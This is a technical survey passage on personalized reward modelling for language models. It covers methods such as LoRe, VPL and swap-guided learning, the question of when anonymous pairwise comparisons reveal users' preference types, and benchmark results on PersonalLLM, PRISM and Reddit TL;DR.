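The PersonalLLM result is weaker evidence than it looks because its simulated users score responses by a weighted average of ten reward models, with non-negative weights that add up to one, which is the form LoRe assumes. The PRISM result is more impressive because PRISM has real users, but Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, found LoRe less accurate than pooled training on PRISM when using a small base model.

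### Eight methods compared

Results like these are hard to compare because researchers use different datasets and base models. Dong and colleagues tested their eight methods under the same conditions on three datasets. P-SOUPS has simulated users with deliberately opposed preferences about expertise, detail and style. Personal-LLM has eight simulated users who disagree less, and the Reddit TL;DR data comes from five real annotators.

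The baseline of separate models had the second-best accuracy overall, behind a reward-model version of P-RLHF that beat it by up to 6%. This version fits a generic user to everyone's data alongside each user's own numbers. Where users disagreed strongly, the gap between methods reached 36%. On Reddit TL;DR, nearly all the methods performed about equally well.

Reward models that share training across users can be accurate on average but inaccurate for a user with unusual preferences. One of the eight users in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A model trained on pooled data predicted this user's preferences poorly, while a separate model predicted them well. P-RLHF, which had the highest average accuracy, was only partly successful for this user.

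Separate models are little use to new users, so Dong and colleagues also tested how well methods adapted to new users with 30, 100 or 300 comparisons. GPO was nearly as accurate as separate models trained on the full data. Giving each new user the reward model of the most similar existing user was barely better than pooled training. However, GPO may not work as well for unusual users, since it did poorly for the Personal-LLM minority in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

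The personalization tax that Dong and colleagues measured came from fitting a separate model to each user. They started with a reward model that did well on tests of safety and reasoning, then continued training it on one user's comparisons at a time. Accuracy on these tests hardly changed with the Reddit data but fell substantially with the other two datasets, probably because a user's comparisons about style do nothing to preserve the model's ability to recognize a dangerous answer or a faulty argument. *One Adapts to Any* suggests combining personalized rewards with a safety model that all users share.

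More capable general models have not removed the need for special training. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, was less than 76% accurate in all three domains. Larger models were not always more accurate, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters beat one with 20 billion from the same family in every domain.

### From predicting preferences to writing responses

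Nearly all these results measure how often a reward model correctly predicts which of two existing responses a user prefers. Rezk and colleagues found that this accuracy is a poor guide to how well the assistant writes for that user, which is what users care about.

They argue that training a separate assistant for each user by reinforcement learning would cost too much. They studied a cheaper method, reward-guided decoding, which leaves the language model unchanged. At each step, the language model proposes several ways to continue the text, and the program picks the one with the highest value of

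log π + λr

where π is the probability that the language model gives the continuation, r is its personalized reward, and λ sets how much the reward counts.

The researchers first checked whether this combined score ranked a user's preferred response above the rejected one. On Reddit TL;DR, methods that were better at predicting preferences were only slightly more likely to do well on this test. The correlation between the two rankings of methods (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones) was between 0.08 and 0.31, depending on the size of the language model. LoRe scored 83% at predicting preferences and 81% with the combined score. A method with a small separate network for each user fell from 77% to between 50% and 55%, which is worse than the language model did without a reward model.

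They then built Pref-LaMP, a test of the writing itself, from researchers' abstracts and titles. An assistant reads an abstract and writes a title, which the test compares with the researcher's own. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the two titles share. The table shows results for a language model with 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Preferences predicted correctly (%) | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model | – | 45.46 |
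| Pooled reward model | 84.96 | 45.96 |
| LoRe | 65.60 | 45.97 |
| PReF | 51.46 | 45.82 |
| User's examples in the prompt | – | 48.90 |

PReF also combines shared features with personal weights. Its accuracy in predicting preferences was little better than chance and 33 points below the pooled model's, but the titles generated with its guidance were about as close to the authors' own as those generated with the pooled model's. All three reward models improved on the unguided language model by about half a point or less.

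Evaluating the text with the same reward model that guided it would have hidden this, because the pooled model's guidance raised its own score for the output 99.9% of the time.

Pref-LaMP is a narrow test. A title depends more on the paper than on its author's taste, and a good title can share few words with the real one. The rejected titles in the preference data came from other papers on similar subjects, so a pooled model could often pick the right title by matching it to the abstract. That may explain why personalization added so little to accuracy.

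The results also apply only to reward-guided decoding, which has to score unfinished text. Barreto and colleagues got better results by choosing among complete responses, although simulated users judged those responses. Rezk and colleagues consider that approach too slow for personalized assistants because it generates many responses and uses only one.

The best method in the table used no reward model. It retrieved some of the user's past comparisons and put them in the prompt. With language models of 3 billion parameters or more, it beat every reward-guided method. By contrast, Barreto and colleagues got chance-level results from putting examples in prompts, and Dong and colleagues found it close to random guessing with Llama 2 7B. The tasks probably account for much of the difference. An author's earlier titles show their style and subject directly, but it is hard to infer from ten comparisons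 that a simulated user dislikes adverbs.

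## How much feedback reveals a user's type

Suppose 1,000 people each compare a direct answer with one containing caveats, and half choose each. Perhaps 500 always want directness and 500 always want caveats, or perhaps nobody cares and everyone picks at random. If the developer records the choices without names, the data can't show which is true, as with the 60/40 split in the running example. Yet personalized reward models would greatly help the divided population and do nothing for the indifferent one.

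The developer can distinguish the two cases by asking each person the same question a second time. Members of the two camps always repeat their answer, while indifferent people repeat it half the time.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this into a measurement. Let D₁ be the probability that one person gives two different answers when asked twice, and D₂ the probability that two different people disagree. Then

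D₂ − D₁ = τ/2

Here τ is persistent disagreement, the variance between people in their average answer when one response counts as +1 and the other as −1. The two camps have D₂ = 1/2 and D₁ = 0, so τ = 1. The indifferent population has D₂ = D₁ = 1/2, so τ = 0. If members of each camp choose their favourite only 80% of the time, they contradict themselves on 32% of repeats, so τ = 0.36.

Some people may also think the responses are tied, or dislike both, and pick one only because the form requires it. The developer can't distinguish them from people who waver by repeating the question, and so has to let annotators decline to choose. Saravanan and colleagues suggest personalizing when persistent disagreement is high, asking further questions when many people decline, and otherwise treating disagreement as noise. In simulations, a rule using only anonymous forced choices picked the right course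 about as often as chance. Only a rule using both repeated questions and the option to decline chose reliably among all three courses.

The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent, given that person's lasting tastes. Someone who has no preference but repeats their earlier answer to seem consistent will look like a committed member of a camp.

### When the more popular response is worse on average

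Anonymous comparisons can also point to the wrong response. Suppose 60% of users gain 0.5 units of utility from response A over response B, and 40% lose 1 unit. Each user follows the Bradley-Terry model with sensitivity s = 5, so a user who gains g from A chooses it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−5g)). Those who gain choose A 92.4% of the time, and those who lose choose it 0.7% of the time.

- A's share of comparisons: 0.6 × 0.924 + 0.4 × 0.007 ≈ 56%
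- A's average advantage: 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.1

A wins most comparisons although B is better on average. The users who dislike A feel twice as strongly as the others, but this barely affects the comparisons, because someone with half as much at stake already picks the option they prefer 92% of the time.

A population of identical users who each gain 0.046 from A would also choose it 56% of the time, and A really is better for them. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) state formally that anonymous comparisons determine how often people prefer one response to another, not how much they prefer it.

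The reversal requires a lopsided population. If users' gains from A were spread symmetrically around their average, the response that won more comparisons would also be better on average. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a method of estimating average preferences that relies on assumptions of this kind. A developer with only anonymous data cannot check them.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove that with one comparison per user, no method can always find the response with the highest average utility, even with infinitely many users. Their proof uses a population that splits 50/50 on every pair of responses. At s = 5, for example, about 20% of users value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. A's average utility is 0.20 and every other response's is 0.08. The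 comparisons would look the same if any other response took A's place, so a method can only guess which response is best.

The loss is limited, though. Gölz and colleagues measure it by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves, in the worst case. With one comparison per user and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

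(s/2) · (1 + e⁻ˢ)/(1 − e⁻ˢ)

which is about 2.5 at s = 5. A voting rule called maximal lotteries, which picks a lottery over responses that no rival beats on average, achieves exactly this bound. Pooled training has a weaker guarantee of about 6.4, and even that can fail once the developer penalizes drift from the original model.

With two or more comparisons per user, a method could in principle use the links between a user's answers to find A. Pooled training does not use those links, and the same lower bound still applies to it. Gölz and colleagues allow a user's answers to be correlated in any way, so asking the same question twice may add no information.

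### What a second answer adds

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends Siththaranjan and colleagues' result that anonymous comparisons can't always reveal the ranking by average value. The extended result holds whenever the probability of choosing a response varies continuously with the difference in reward, so the problem doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry formula.

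They then ask what a developer could do with a little more information, namely pairs of comparisons known to come from the same person. These reveal how much choice probabilities vary between people, which allows an approximate correction:

average choice probability ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) · V

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), m is the average difference in reward, V is its variance across users, and σ″ is the second derivative of σ. Pooled training in effect treats V as zero.

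In the 60/40 example, pooled training estimates A's average advantage at 0.046, but the true figure is −0.1. The correction changes the estimate to −0.26, which has the right sign but is far too large in magnitude, because users differ too much for the approximation to be accurate.

No formula can make two answers per user sufficient in general. The table shows two populations, again with s = 5, that produce identical data when every user compares A and B twice.

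| | 80% choose A 60% of the time; 20% choose it 10% of the time | 80% choose A 40% of the time; 20% choose it 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A both times | 29% | 29% |
| One of each | 42% | 42% |
| B both times | 29% | 29% |
| A three times out of three | 17.3% | 19.7% |
| A's average advantage | −0.023 | +0.023 |

A third answer separates these populations, but others exist that match on three answers and differ on the fourth, and so on.

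### How many repeats are enough

In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) study how to rank AI models by average utility across users and tasks. A user doing a particular task compares the same two models several times, and the answers are independent Bradley-Terry choices with a known sensitivity. Aiyer and Shao assume nothing about how one user's utilities relate to another's, or how a user's utilities vary between tasks.

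If each user answers n times, the data determine only the first n moments of the distribution of choice probabilities, meaning the averages of p, p², …, pⁿ. The populations in the table share their first two moments. For every n, there are populations that share their first n moments but rank the models in opposite orders. However, the largest difference in average utility that can go undetected in this way shrinks exponentially as n grows, so the number of repeats needed grows only as log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference the ranking has to get right. Aiyer and Shao prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate, and give three that achieve it.

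An obvious algorithm does much worse. It estimates each user's utility difference by maximum likelihood, restricts the estimate to the possible range, and averages across users. For a user at the top of the range, the restriction removes overestimates but not underestimates, so the estimate is too low on average. Adding users doesn't remove this bias, and the number of repeats needed grows at least as fast as 1/Δ².

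One of the better algorithms counts how often a user chose A, say w times out of n, and estimates the difference as

(H_w − H_{n−w})/s

where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, and H₀ = 0. The estimate for any one user can be far off, but its average error shrinks exponentially with n.

The number of comparisons needed may still be large even if it grows logarithmically, because the constants depend on the sensitivity. In the 60/40 example, this algorithm gives A a positive average advantage until each user has made about 27 comparisons, however many users there are. Users who lose 1 unit from A choose it about once in 150 comparisons, and users who lost only half a unit would choose it about once in 13. It takes a fair number of answers to tell these rates apart, and A's average advantage would be positive if the loss were only half a unit.

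Another of their algorithms draws the number of repeats for each user and task at random. Most people answer only once or twice, a few answer many times, and the algorithm gives the rare long runs extra weight. In one set of simulations, the average number of comparisons stayed between 1 and 2.24 even for very small differences. A developer who needs only the population's average could therefore question a few people at length, but this does little to personalize the assistant for everyone else.

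### A panel with one member of each type

Shirali and colleagues also consider much richer data, in which one user of every type judges every pair of responses. They study direct methods, which train the assistant on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. They find that one such method learns the best policy for the average user, using only the pairs on which all the judges agree.

This works because σ(t)/σ(−t) = eᵗ. The odds that everyone chooses A rather than everyone choosing B are the product of the individual odds, so the logarithm of these odds is the sum of the differences in reward. The relative frequency of the two unanimous verdicts therefore reflects the strength of users' preferences, which a vote count does not show.

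If five people matched the 60/40 example, with three gaining 0.5 from A and two losing 1, about 92% of their unanimous verdicts would favor B. But they would be unanimous only about once in 2,100 comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any direct method of this form that converges on the right answer has to ignore every disagreement.

They tested the idea with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Reward models trained on unanimous verdicts agreed with the true average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for models trained on pooled verdicts. A real panel might run short of unanimous verdicts, but the simulation redrew the types' answers until they agreed.

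Where it is feasible, Shirali and colleagues recommend training a reward model for each type and averaging the results. This avoids the waste, but the developer must already know everyone's type.

### Choosing among three responses

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that developers can learn the distribution of types from one question per person if each person picks the best of three responses instead of two.

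Suppose half of users like directness and half dislike it equally strongly. When the developer shows any two responses, the opposite tastes cancel and the choices split 50/50, just as they would if every user were indifferent. The two populations choose differently when the developer shows three responses: a direct answer, one with moderate caveats and one with heavy caveats. If these have directness scores of 1, 0 and −1, and users' weights on directness are 2 and −2, then 44% choose the direct answer, 12% the moderate one and 44% the heavily hedged one. An indifferent population would choose each a third of the time.

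Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a 2012 theorem from econometrics. It shows that choices among three or more options determine the whole distribution of tastes if the following conditions hold:

- Each user's reward is a weighted sum of known features.
- The features vary enough between responses.
- The responses a person sees don't depend on that person's tastes.
- Extreme tastes are not too common.

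The theorem also assumes unlimited users. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) similarly finds that, in a model where a user's valuations of different responses are correlated, the averages and correlations can be recovered from best-of-three choices but not from pairwise comparisons.

However, the paper's claim that pairwise comparisons are fundamentally insufficient needs qualifying. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, consider a population of exactly two types, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores for the same items. They prove that with five or more items, anonymous pairwise comparisons almost always determine both types' scores and their shares of the population.

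Counting unknowns suggests why five items are needed. With two types and five items, each type has four free scores, which makes eight unknowns, and the share of users in one type is a ninth. Five items form ten pairs, each with a known win rate, so there are enough win rates to cover the unknowns. With four items, there are seven unknowns and only six win rates.

"Almost always" means that the exceptions would have probability zero if scores and shares were drawn at random from a continuous range. Two equal camps with exactly opposite tastes are one such exception, so they serve as a counterexample for Chidambaram and colleagues. The two results are compatible because one allows any distribution of tastes and the other allows only two types. The 2022 theorem also assumes that the developer knows every win rate exactly, and a population close to an exception might require impractically precise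 data.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested their proposal with simulated users of three personality types, two of them exact opposites, who each made one choice. Their algorithm, EM-DPO, repeatedly estimates how likely each user is to belong to each type and retrains one model per type using those estimates. For the opposed types, the best of these models predicted preferences with these accuracies:

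| Training data | First opposed type | Second opposed type |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between two, pooled | 53% | 51% |
| Choices between two, EM-DPO | 52% | 55% |
| Choices among three, EM-DPO | 58% | 58% |
| Known types | 76% | 77% |

A third option helped, but most of the gap remained. A guarantee that unlimited data would reveal the types is weak evidence of how well a finite dataset will do.

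### What clusters and shared features save

The results so far mostly concern a population's average or its mix of types. Personalization also requires knowing which type a particular user belongs to, or what that user's weights are. Two papers from 2015 calculate how many fewer comparisons this takes with feedback from other people.

*Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) studies users who fall into K types of equal size, with identical Bradley-Terry scores within each type. All users compare randomly chosen pairs from the same list of items. The algorithm calculates each item's wins minus its losses for each user, groups users with similar totals, and fits one set of scores to each group. The totals are far less noisy than the raw comparisons because each one combines all of a user's comparisons involving an item.

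When there are about as many users as items, roughly K² comparisons per user, multiplied by logarithmic factors, are enough to put most users in the right group. With 1,000 users, the theorem allows about 14% of each group to be wrong. The hidden constants are also enormous. With two types, 1,000 users and 1,000 items, each user would have to compare about 340,000 pairs to meet the theorem's condition. That figure reflects the method of proof more than the number of comparisons needed in practice, so the theorem describes how the requirement grows but can't be used to decide how many comparisons to collect.

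Users need not fall into separate groups. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, instead assume that everyone's scores are combinations of d shared features, as in the reward-feature models described earlier. They prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, about

d × (1 + items/users)

comparisons per user are both necessary and sufficient. With ten features, 10,000 users and 1,000 items, the formula gives 11. Learning each user's scores in isolation would take a number that grows with the length of the list.

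The theorem requires that no combination of user and item appears far more often than others. Its guarantee applies to the average error across users, so errors can still be large for a few people with unusual tastes.

The theorem also covers only a fixed list of items, so it doesn't show how well the text-based features in LoRe and similar methods generalize to new responses.

### The minimum each user has to supply

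Some of the information about a user's preferences has to come from that user, however many other people give feedback. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022) show this in *One for All* with a model in which each item is a point in a space of d features. Each user has an ideal point in that space and prefers items closer to it. All users share the same measure of distance, which the developer has to learn.

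With ten features, learning the measure of closeness and one user's ideal point together takes at least 65 measurements. Learning the measure from a thousand users' answers together brings the average down to just over ten measurements per user. The average can't go below ten, because only a user's own answers depend on that user's ideal point. These counts assume that each answer reveals exactly how much closer one item is than the other, but real comparisons reveal only which item the user chose, sometimes by mistake.

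Knowing the possible types in advance helps, but one choice between two responses still provides at most one bit of information. Barreto and colleagues' simulated population had 8,192 possible users, so identifying one of them exactly would take at least 13 comparisons, even if each were chosen perfectly. A model can predict many of a user's choices without identifying the user exactly, and theirs did so after ten comparisons.

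When there are only two types and the developer knows both, a few questions may be enough to identify a user's type. Suppose the types are equally common and favour different answers to each question, and users choose their type's favourite 80% of the time. The majority of a user's answers then indicates the correct type 80% of the time after one answer, 90% after three and 94% after five. If users choose their type's favourite only 60% of the time, three answers identify the type correctly 65% of the time, and it takes about 65 answers to reach 95%. The questions can all be different, so the user's memory of earlier answers matters less.

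Real datasets mostly fall at the low end of this range. Aiyer and Shao point to Arena, a website where people enter prompts and compare the responses of two unnamed AI models. Its January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three per user. A user's votes may also involve different tasks or pairs of models, so they are not the repeats that the theorem requires. PRISM's training data has fewer than four comparisons per user. Some people vote far more often than average, but they may not have typical tastes.

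Recruiting more people who each answer once or twice can improve the shared features, which is why Barreto and colleagues' bound favours many raters over many comparisons from each. But it adds nothing to what the developer knows about Ana. After three votes, a model can assign Ana to one of a few sharply different types if it has learned those types from other people. For finer differences, it will estimate what Ana wants mostly from what other users want.

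## Neural networks that infer a hidden variable for each user

If a model has to infer most of Ana's tastes from what other people like, the developer can train a network to do this well. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to do so, variational preference learning (VPL), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. One network estimates a user's tastes from a few past comparisons, and another uses the estimate to score responses.

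### How variational preference learning works

To score a new response for Ana, the program goes through four steps:

1. A language model converts the prompts and responses in Ana's past comparisons into lists of numbers.
2. The encoder, a neural network, takes in these numbers and Ana's choices. It outputs a mean and a variance for each entry of a taste vector, z. The means are a best guess at Ana's tastes, and the variances show how uncertain the guess is.
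3. The program draws a vector z from this distribution.
4. The decoder, another network, takes in z and the new response and outputs a score, r(x, y, z). The Bradley-Terry formula turns differences in score into choice probabilities, as usual.

As with the reward-feature model, the developer only needs to know which comparisons came from the same person, and the entries of z have no preset meaning. The reward-feature model and LoRe have to fit weights to each new user, but this method only runs the new user's comparisons through the trained encoder.

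Training adjusts both networks to maximize the average, over users and their comparisons, of

log P(y ≻ y′ | x, z) − γ · KL(q ‖ p)

Here y is the response the user chose, q is the encoder's distribution for that user, and p is the prior distribution, which is the same for all users. In the standard version, every entry of z has mean 0 and variance 1 under the prior. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p, and γ weights this divergence.

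The log-probability is higher when the decoder predicts the user's choices well, so it favours taste vectors that carry useful information. The KL term pulls every user towards the same centre. For one entry with mean m and variance v, it equals

½(m² + v − 1 − ln v)

This penalty is zero when m = 0 and v = 1. A confident estimate that Ana is unusual, such as m = 2 and v = 0.25, gives a penalty of 2.3. The penalty discourages the encoder from assigning people precise and extreme tastes based on a few choices. Someone whose comparisons reveal little therefore stays near the centre and gets roughly the scores of a typical user.

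These scores are difficult to use for training an assistant because comparisons don't reveal the scale of a person's rewards. The decoder may produce scores in the hundreds for Ana and in single digits for Ben. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each score with the average probability that the response would beat others in the data, which is always between 0 and 1. They trained assistants this way only in simulated robot tasks, such as moving a box to the user's preferred spot on a table. In one of these tasks, choosing the questions that would reveal most about z halved the number needed.

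With language models, the researchers tested only how well the decoder predicted choices. They built simulated users from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 has scored responses for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Each of four user types always prefers the response with the higher score on one of these qualities. After the researchers removed pairs on which all the types agreed, VPL predicted 61.5% of choices correctly and pooled training predicted 53.5%. When they trained on the honesty type alone, both methods reached 77%. This suggests that VPL was still much less accurate than a model that knew each user's type could be.

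### Posterior collapse

The objective doesn't force z to carry information. If the encoder outputs mean 0 and variance 1 for every user, the penalty disappears and z is random noise. The decoder then predicts best if it ignores z, so every user gets the same scores. The developer still has a vector for each user, but the result is a single pooled reward model. Statisticians call this posterior collapse, because the encoder's distribution for each user (the posterior) collapses into the prior. It is a familiar problem in variational autoencoders, on which VPL is modelled.

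Collapse can improve the training objective even when users' tastes differ. Suppose two equal camps always disagree about one pair of responses in ten and agree about the rest. Knowing a user's camp raises the log-probability of a choice by 0.69 on the disputed pairs and doesn't change it on the others, for an average gain of 0.07. A taste entry as confident as the one above adds a penalty of 2.3γ, so it improves the objective only if γ is below about 0.03.

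But a much smaller γ doesn't always prevent collapse. In *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found collapse with values as low as 0.0000003. They suggest that noisy choices and complicated text make the encoder's output unreliable, while the decoder can explain many choices from the responses' text alone. Once the decoder stops using z, training does little to improve the encoder.

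### The swapped-user test

Kim and Kim devised a simple check for collapse. They swap the chosen and rejected responses in each of a user's comparisons, then feed the original and swapped sets to the encoder. The swapped set represents an imaginary user with exactly opposite tastes, so a working encoder should encode the two differently.

They first tried this on Pets, a dataset in which every response describes an animal. Its two types of user both like birds most and rabbits least, but disagree about cats and dogs. With a 3-billion-parameter base model, swapping reversed the signs of the encoder's means and left its variances unchanged. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the encoder gave the same output for both versions.

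They then used larger UltraFeedback datasets with either two types of user (helpfulness and honesty) or all four. GPT-4's scores again determined each simulated user's preferences. The table shows the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly, averaged over three runs.

| Base model | Method | Pets | Two types | Four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Pooled training | 57.5 | 62.3 | 57.1 |
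| 3 billion | VPL | 99.7 | 62.4 | 57.0 |
| 3 billion | Swap-guided | 100.0 | 63.3 | 61.6 |
| 8 billion | Pooled training | 60.7 | 62.6 | 57.4 |
| 8 billion | VPL | 75.3 | 62.7 | 57.1 |
| 8 billion | Swap-guided | 100.0 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

Kim and Kim also counted active dimensions, the entries of z whose mean varies noticeably between users. On the four-type data, VPL had no active dimensions with either base model at any of the three values of γ they tried, and its accuracy matched that of pooled training. With the swap-guided method, between 77% and 96% of dimensions stayed active. The higher accuracy that Poddar and colleagues reported for VPL came from a different base model and a smaller dataset filtered for disagreement.

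Having many active dimensions does not guarantee better predictions, though. On the two-type data, about 90% of VPL's dimensions were active at the value of γ used in the table, yet VPL predicted choices no better than pooled training. The count shows only that the encoder's output differs between users, which could happen because they answered different questions rather than because they have different tastes.

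### How swap-guided learning prevents collapse

Kim and Kim's remedy makes three changes to VPL. The first is an extra penalty during training, when the encoder processes each user's comparisons in both the original and the swapped form. The penalty is smallest when the two sets of means point in opposite directions and the variances have the same pattern. It encourages the behaviour seen in the encoder that worked on Pets.

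The method also shifts and rescales z twice, so that the distribution of tastes need not follow a single bell curve. Each shift uses the part of the encoder's output that reverses when the choices are swapped, and each rescaling uses the part that stays the same. The decoder then uses z to adjust its whole internal representation of a response, and can reduce the adjustment when z is uninformative.

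The transformations improved accuracy the most. Without them, the other two changes together left accuracy on the four-type data at 57%. The transformations alone raised it to 59%, and adding either of the other changes brought it to 62%. The full method took less than 2% more computing time than VPL.

The swap-guided method's advantage shrank when users supplied little feedback. The main experiments gave the encoder up to eight comparisons per user. With two to four, the method scored 58.1% on the four-type data, compared with 56.9% for pooled training. VPL kept 31% of its dimensions active in this test but was no more accurate than pooled training.

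Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, encountered collapse when training on comparisons that never leave users' devices. They replaced the common prior with a mixture of other users' distributions, which can give similar users more weight, and pulled each user's vector towards one of several prototypes. In their tests, half the users had only comparisons about helpfulness and half had only comparisons about harmlessness. For users absent from training, GPT-4o judged the new method's responses more helpful than an untuned model's 63% of the time, compared with 49% for plain VPL. However, the researchers had set the number of prototypes to two because they knew there were two groups.

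### Keeping track of uncertainty

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* combines an encoder with the shared reward features described earlier. The encoder produces a mean and a variance from each of a user's comparisons separately, and the method then combines them:

1/v = 1/v₁ + 1/v₂ + …

m = v · (m₁/v₁ + m₂/v₂ + …)

Clear comparisons, which have small variances, count for more. If every comparison has a variance of 1, combining three gives a variance of 0.33, and combining thirty gives 0.033. The method then measures how close the user's distribution is to each of 8 or 12 learned profiles. Each profile has its own reward feature, and closer profiles get more weight in the user's scores.

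Training also moves predictions closer to 50% when the features disagree. Suppose one feature puts response y ahead by 3 points and another puts it behind by 1. For a user who weights both equally, the average lead is 1 point, and the standard Bradley-Terry formula gives a 73% chance of choosing y. The new method divides the average lead by √(1 + πs²/8), where s² is the variance of the leads (here 4), and predicts 65%. For a user with all their weight on one feature that puts y ahead by 1 point, the variance is 0, so the prediction is still 73%.

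The combined variance v doesn't reflect the uncertainty caused by contradictions among Ana's choices. The encoder sets each comparison's variance without using the others, so v falls just as fast when half of her choices contradict the other half as when they all agree.

The table shows average accuracy for users in the training data and new users. The PersonalLLM figures are for its most diverse version.

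| Method | PersonalLLM | Reddit TL;DR | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 90.4 | 60.9 | 60.1 |
| VPL | 86.6 | 57.7 | 59.2 |
| LoRe | 89.0 | 61.7 | 60.0 |
| Variational reward factorization | 95.3 | 62.9 | 61.8 |

The new method is about five points more accurate than pooled training with PersonalLLM's simulated users and two points more accurate with the real users in the other datasets. Its probabilities improved more than its accuracy did. On PRISM, the typical gap between how confident the model was and how often it was right fell from 8.4 percentage points to 2.7. This gap did not improve on the version of Reddit TL;DR in the table. Better probabilities could still help a developer decide, for example, when an assistant should ask a question instead of guessing.

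### Written profiles

Users can't interpret the taste vectors that describe them. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) uses a written description instead. A language model guesses why a user made each choice and predicts the choice from that explanation. The program discards explanations that led to wrong predictions, then keeps the set that best predicts some held-back comparisons. The model writes a short persona from this set, and the program selects a few of the user's past comparisons as examples. A language model with the persona and examples in its prompt can then judge new responses on the user's behalf.

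The researchers tested this on 131 users of Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) and 723 from PRISM. They kept only conversations where users' tastes seemed likely to matter and pairs of responses on which AI judges disagreed. The table gives the percentage accuracy for a 70-billion-parameter language model.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without a profile | 56.7 | 54.4 |
| Judge with persona | 53.7 | 53.8 |
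| Judge with examples | 62.0 | 57.8 |
| Judge with persona and examples | 62.0 | 57.0 |
| Pooled reward model | 71.5 | 63.5 |
| Pooled reward model with persona | 72.2 | 64.0 |

The examples account for all of the judge's improvement here. Personas were more useful to an 8-billion-parameter judge. Its accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose from 53.7% to 59.2% when it wrote personas using instructions refined with the larger model. The complete profile also helped in 12 of 14 tests on Qwen, GPT and Gemini models, by up to about three points.

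The pooled reward model beat every judge in the table without any information about the individual user. It had an advantage because the researchers trained it on the much larger unfiltered dataset. Adding personas raised its accuracy by about half a point, well within the margin of error.

PLUS, which Nam, Wan and colleagues proposed in 2025, also replaces the vector with a text summary of the user. It uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write summaries that help a reward model predict the user's choices.

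Written profiles have advantages that accuracy doesn't measure. Users can read and correct them. A vector works only with the decoder it was trained with, but Ryan and colleagues found that a profile written by one model usually works with another.

### Constructed types and real people

The UltraFeedback experiments are easier than serving real users in several ways. There are only two or four types of user, and every new user belongs to a type that appeared in training. Except in tests with added noise, users always prefer the answer that GPT-4 scored higher on their chosen quality. Their past comparisons also come from a fixed survey pool, which has only 16 comparisons in Kim and Kim's data, so an encoder could do well by learning which answers go with which type. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that their users are synthetic and that real preferences would have to come from ordinary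 conversation.

The experiments show that an encoder can recover a user's type from a few answers when distinct types exist. But VPL has performed poorly with real people. It scored below pooled training on Reddit TL;DR and PRISM in the tests of variational reward factorization. In Ryan and colleagues' tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, VPL reached 58.2% on PRISM and 54.9% on Chatbot Arena, compared with 64.3% and 68.3% for the pooled model trained on more data. Kim and Kim tested swap-guided learning only on constructed users, so their results don't show whether preventing collapse would close this gap.

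Low accuracy with real people is also hard to interpret, because these datasets lack the repeated questions needed to distinguish lasting tastes from careless answers. Researchers do not have a true type to check a real person's vector against, either.

Ryan and colleagues had a partial substitute, because PRISM users had said in a sentence or two what they wanted from an AI model. GPT-4o mini compared these statements with the personas written by the 70-billion-parameter model. It rated 56% of personas a strong match for their own user's statement, but also rated about 46% a strong match for a random user's statement. Most of what the personas got right was therefore also true of many other users.

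## How shared parameters combine users

Every practical design described so far learns partly from other people. Even separate reward models start from the same pretrained network. This conflicts with one premise of the argument for personalization, that other users' feedback does not shape a given user's model. Other users affect Ana's scores in four ways:

- The developer fits the shared features to everyone's comparisons at once, so people who supply more comparisons have more influence over what the features measure.
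- Ana's model cannot express a taste that no combination of the features captures.
- Regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme estimates, pulls Ana's weights towards those of the population.
- Everyone's model inherits the abilities and biases of the same base model.

### Which tastes the features capture

Suppose a developer has 100 users and room for only one shared feature, on which each user can have a positive or negative weight. Ninety users care only about directness, which 54 like and 36 dislike. The other ten care only about whether a response cites sources, and all ten like it to. All users' preferences are equally strong, and the two qualities vary independently and by the same amount across responses.

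The feature can measure directness, sourcing or a mixture, which we can write as cos θ × directness + sin θ × sourcing. With the best weight for each user, it explains a share cos²θ of the variation in a directness user's scores and sin²θ of the variation in a sourcing user's. If everyone supplies the same number of comparisons and the developer minimizes the total squared error in the scores, the best feature maximizes

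90 cos²θ + 10 sin²θ

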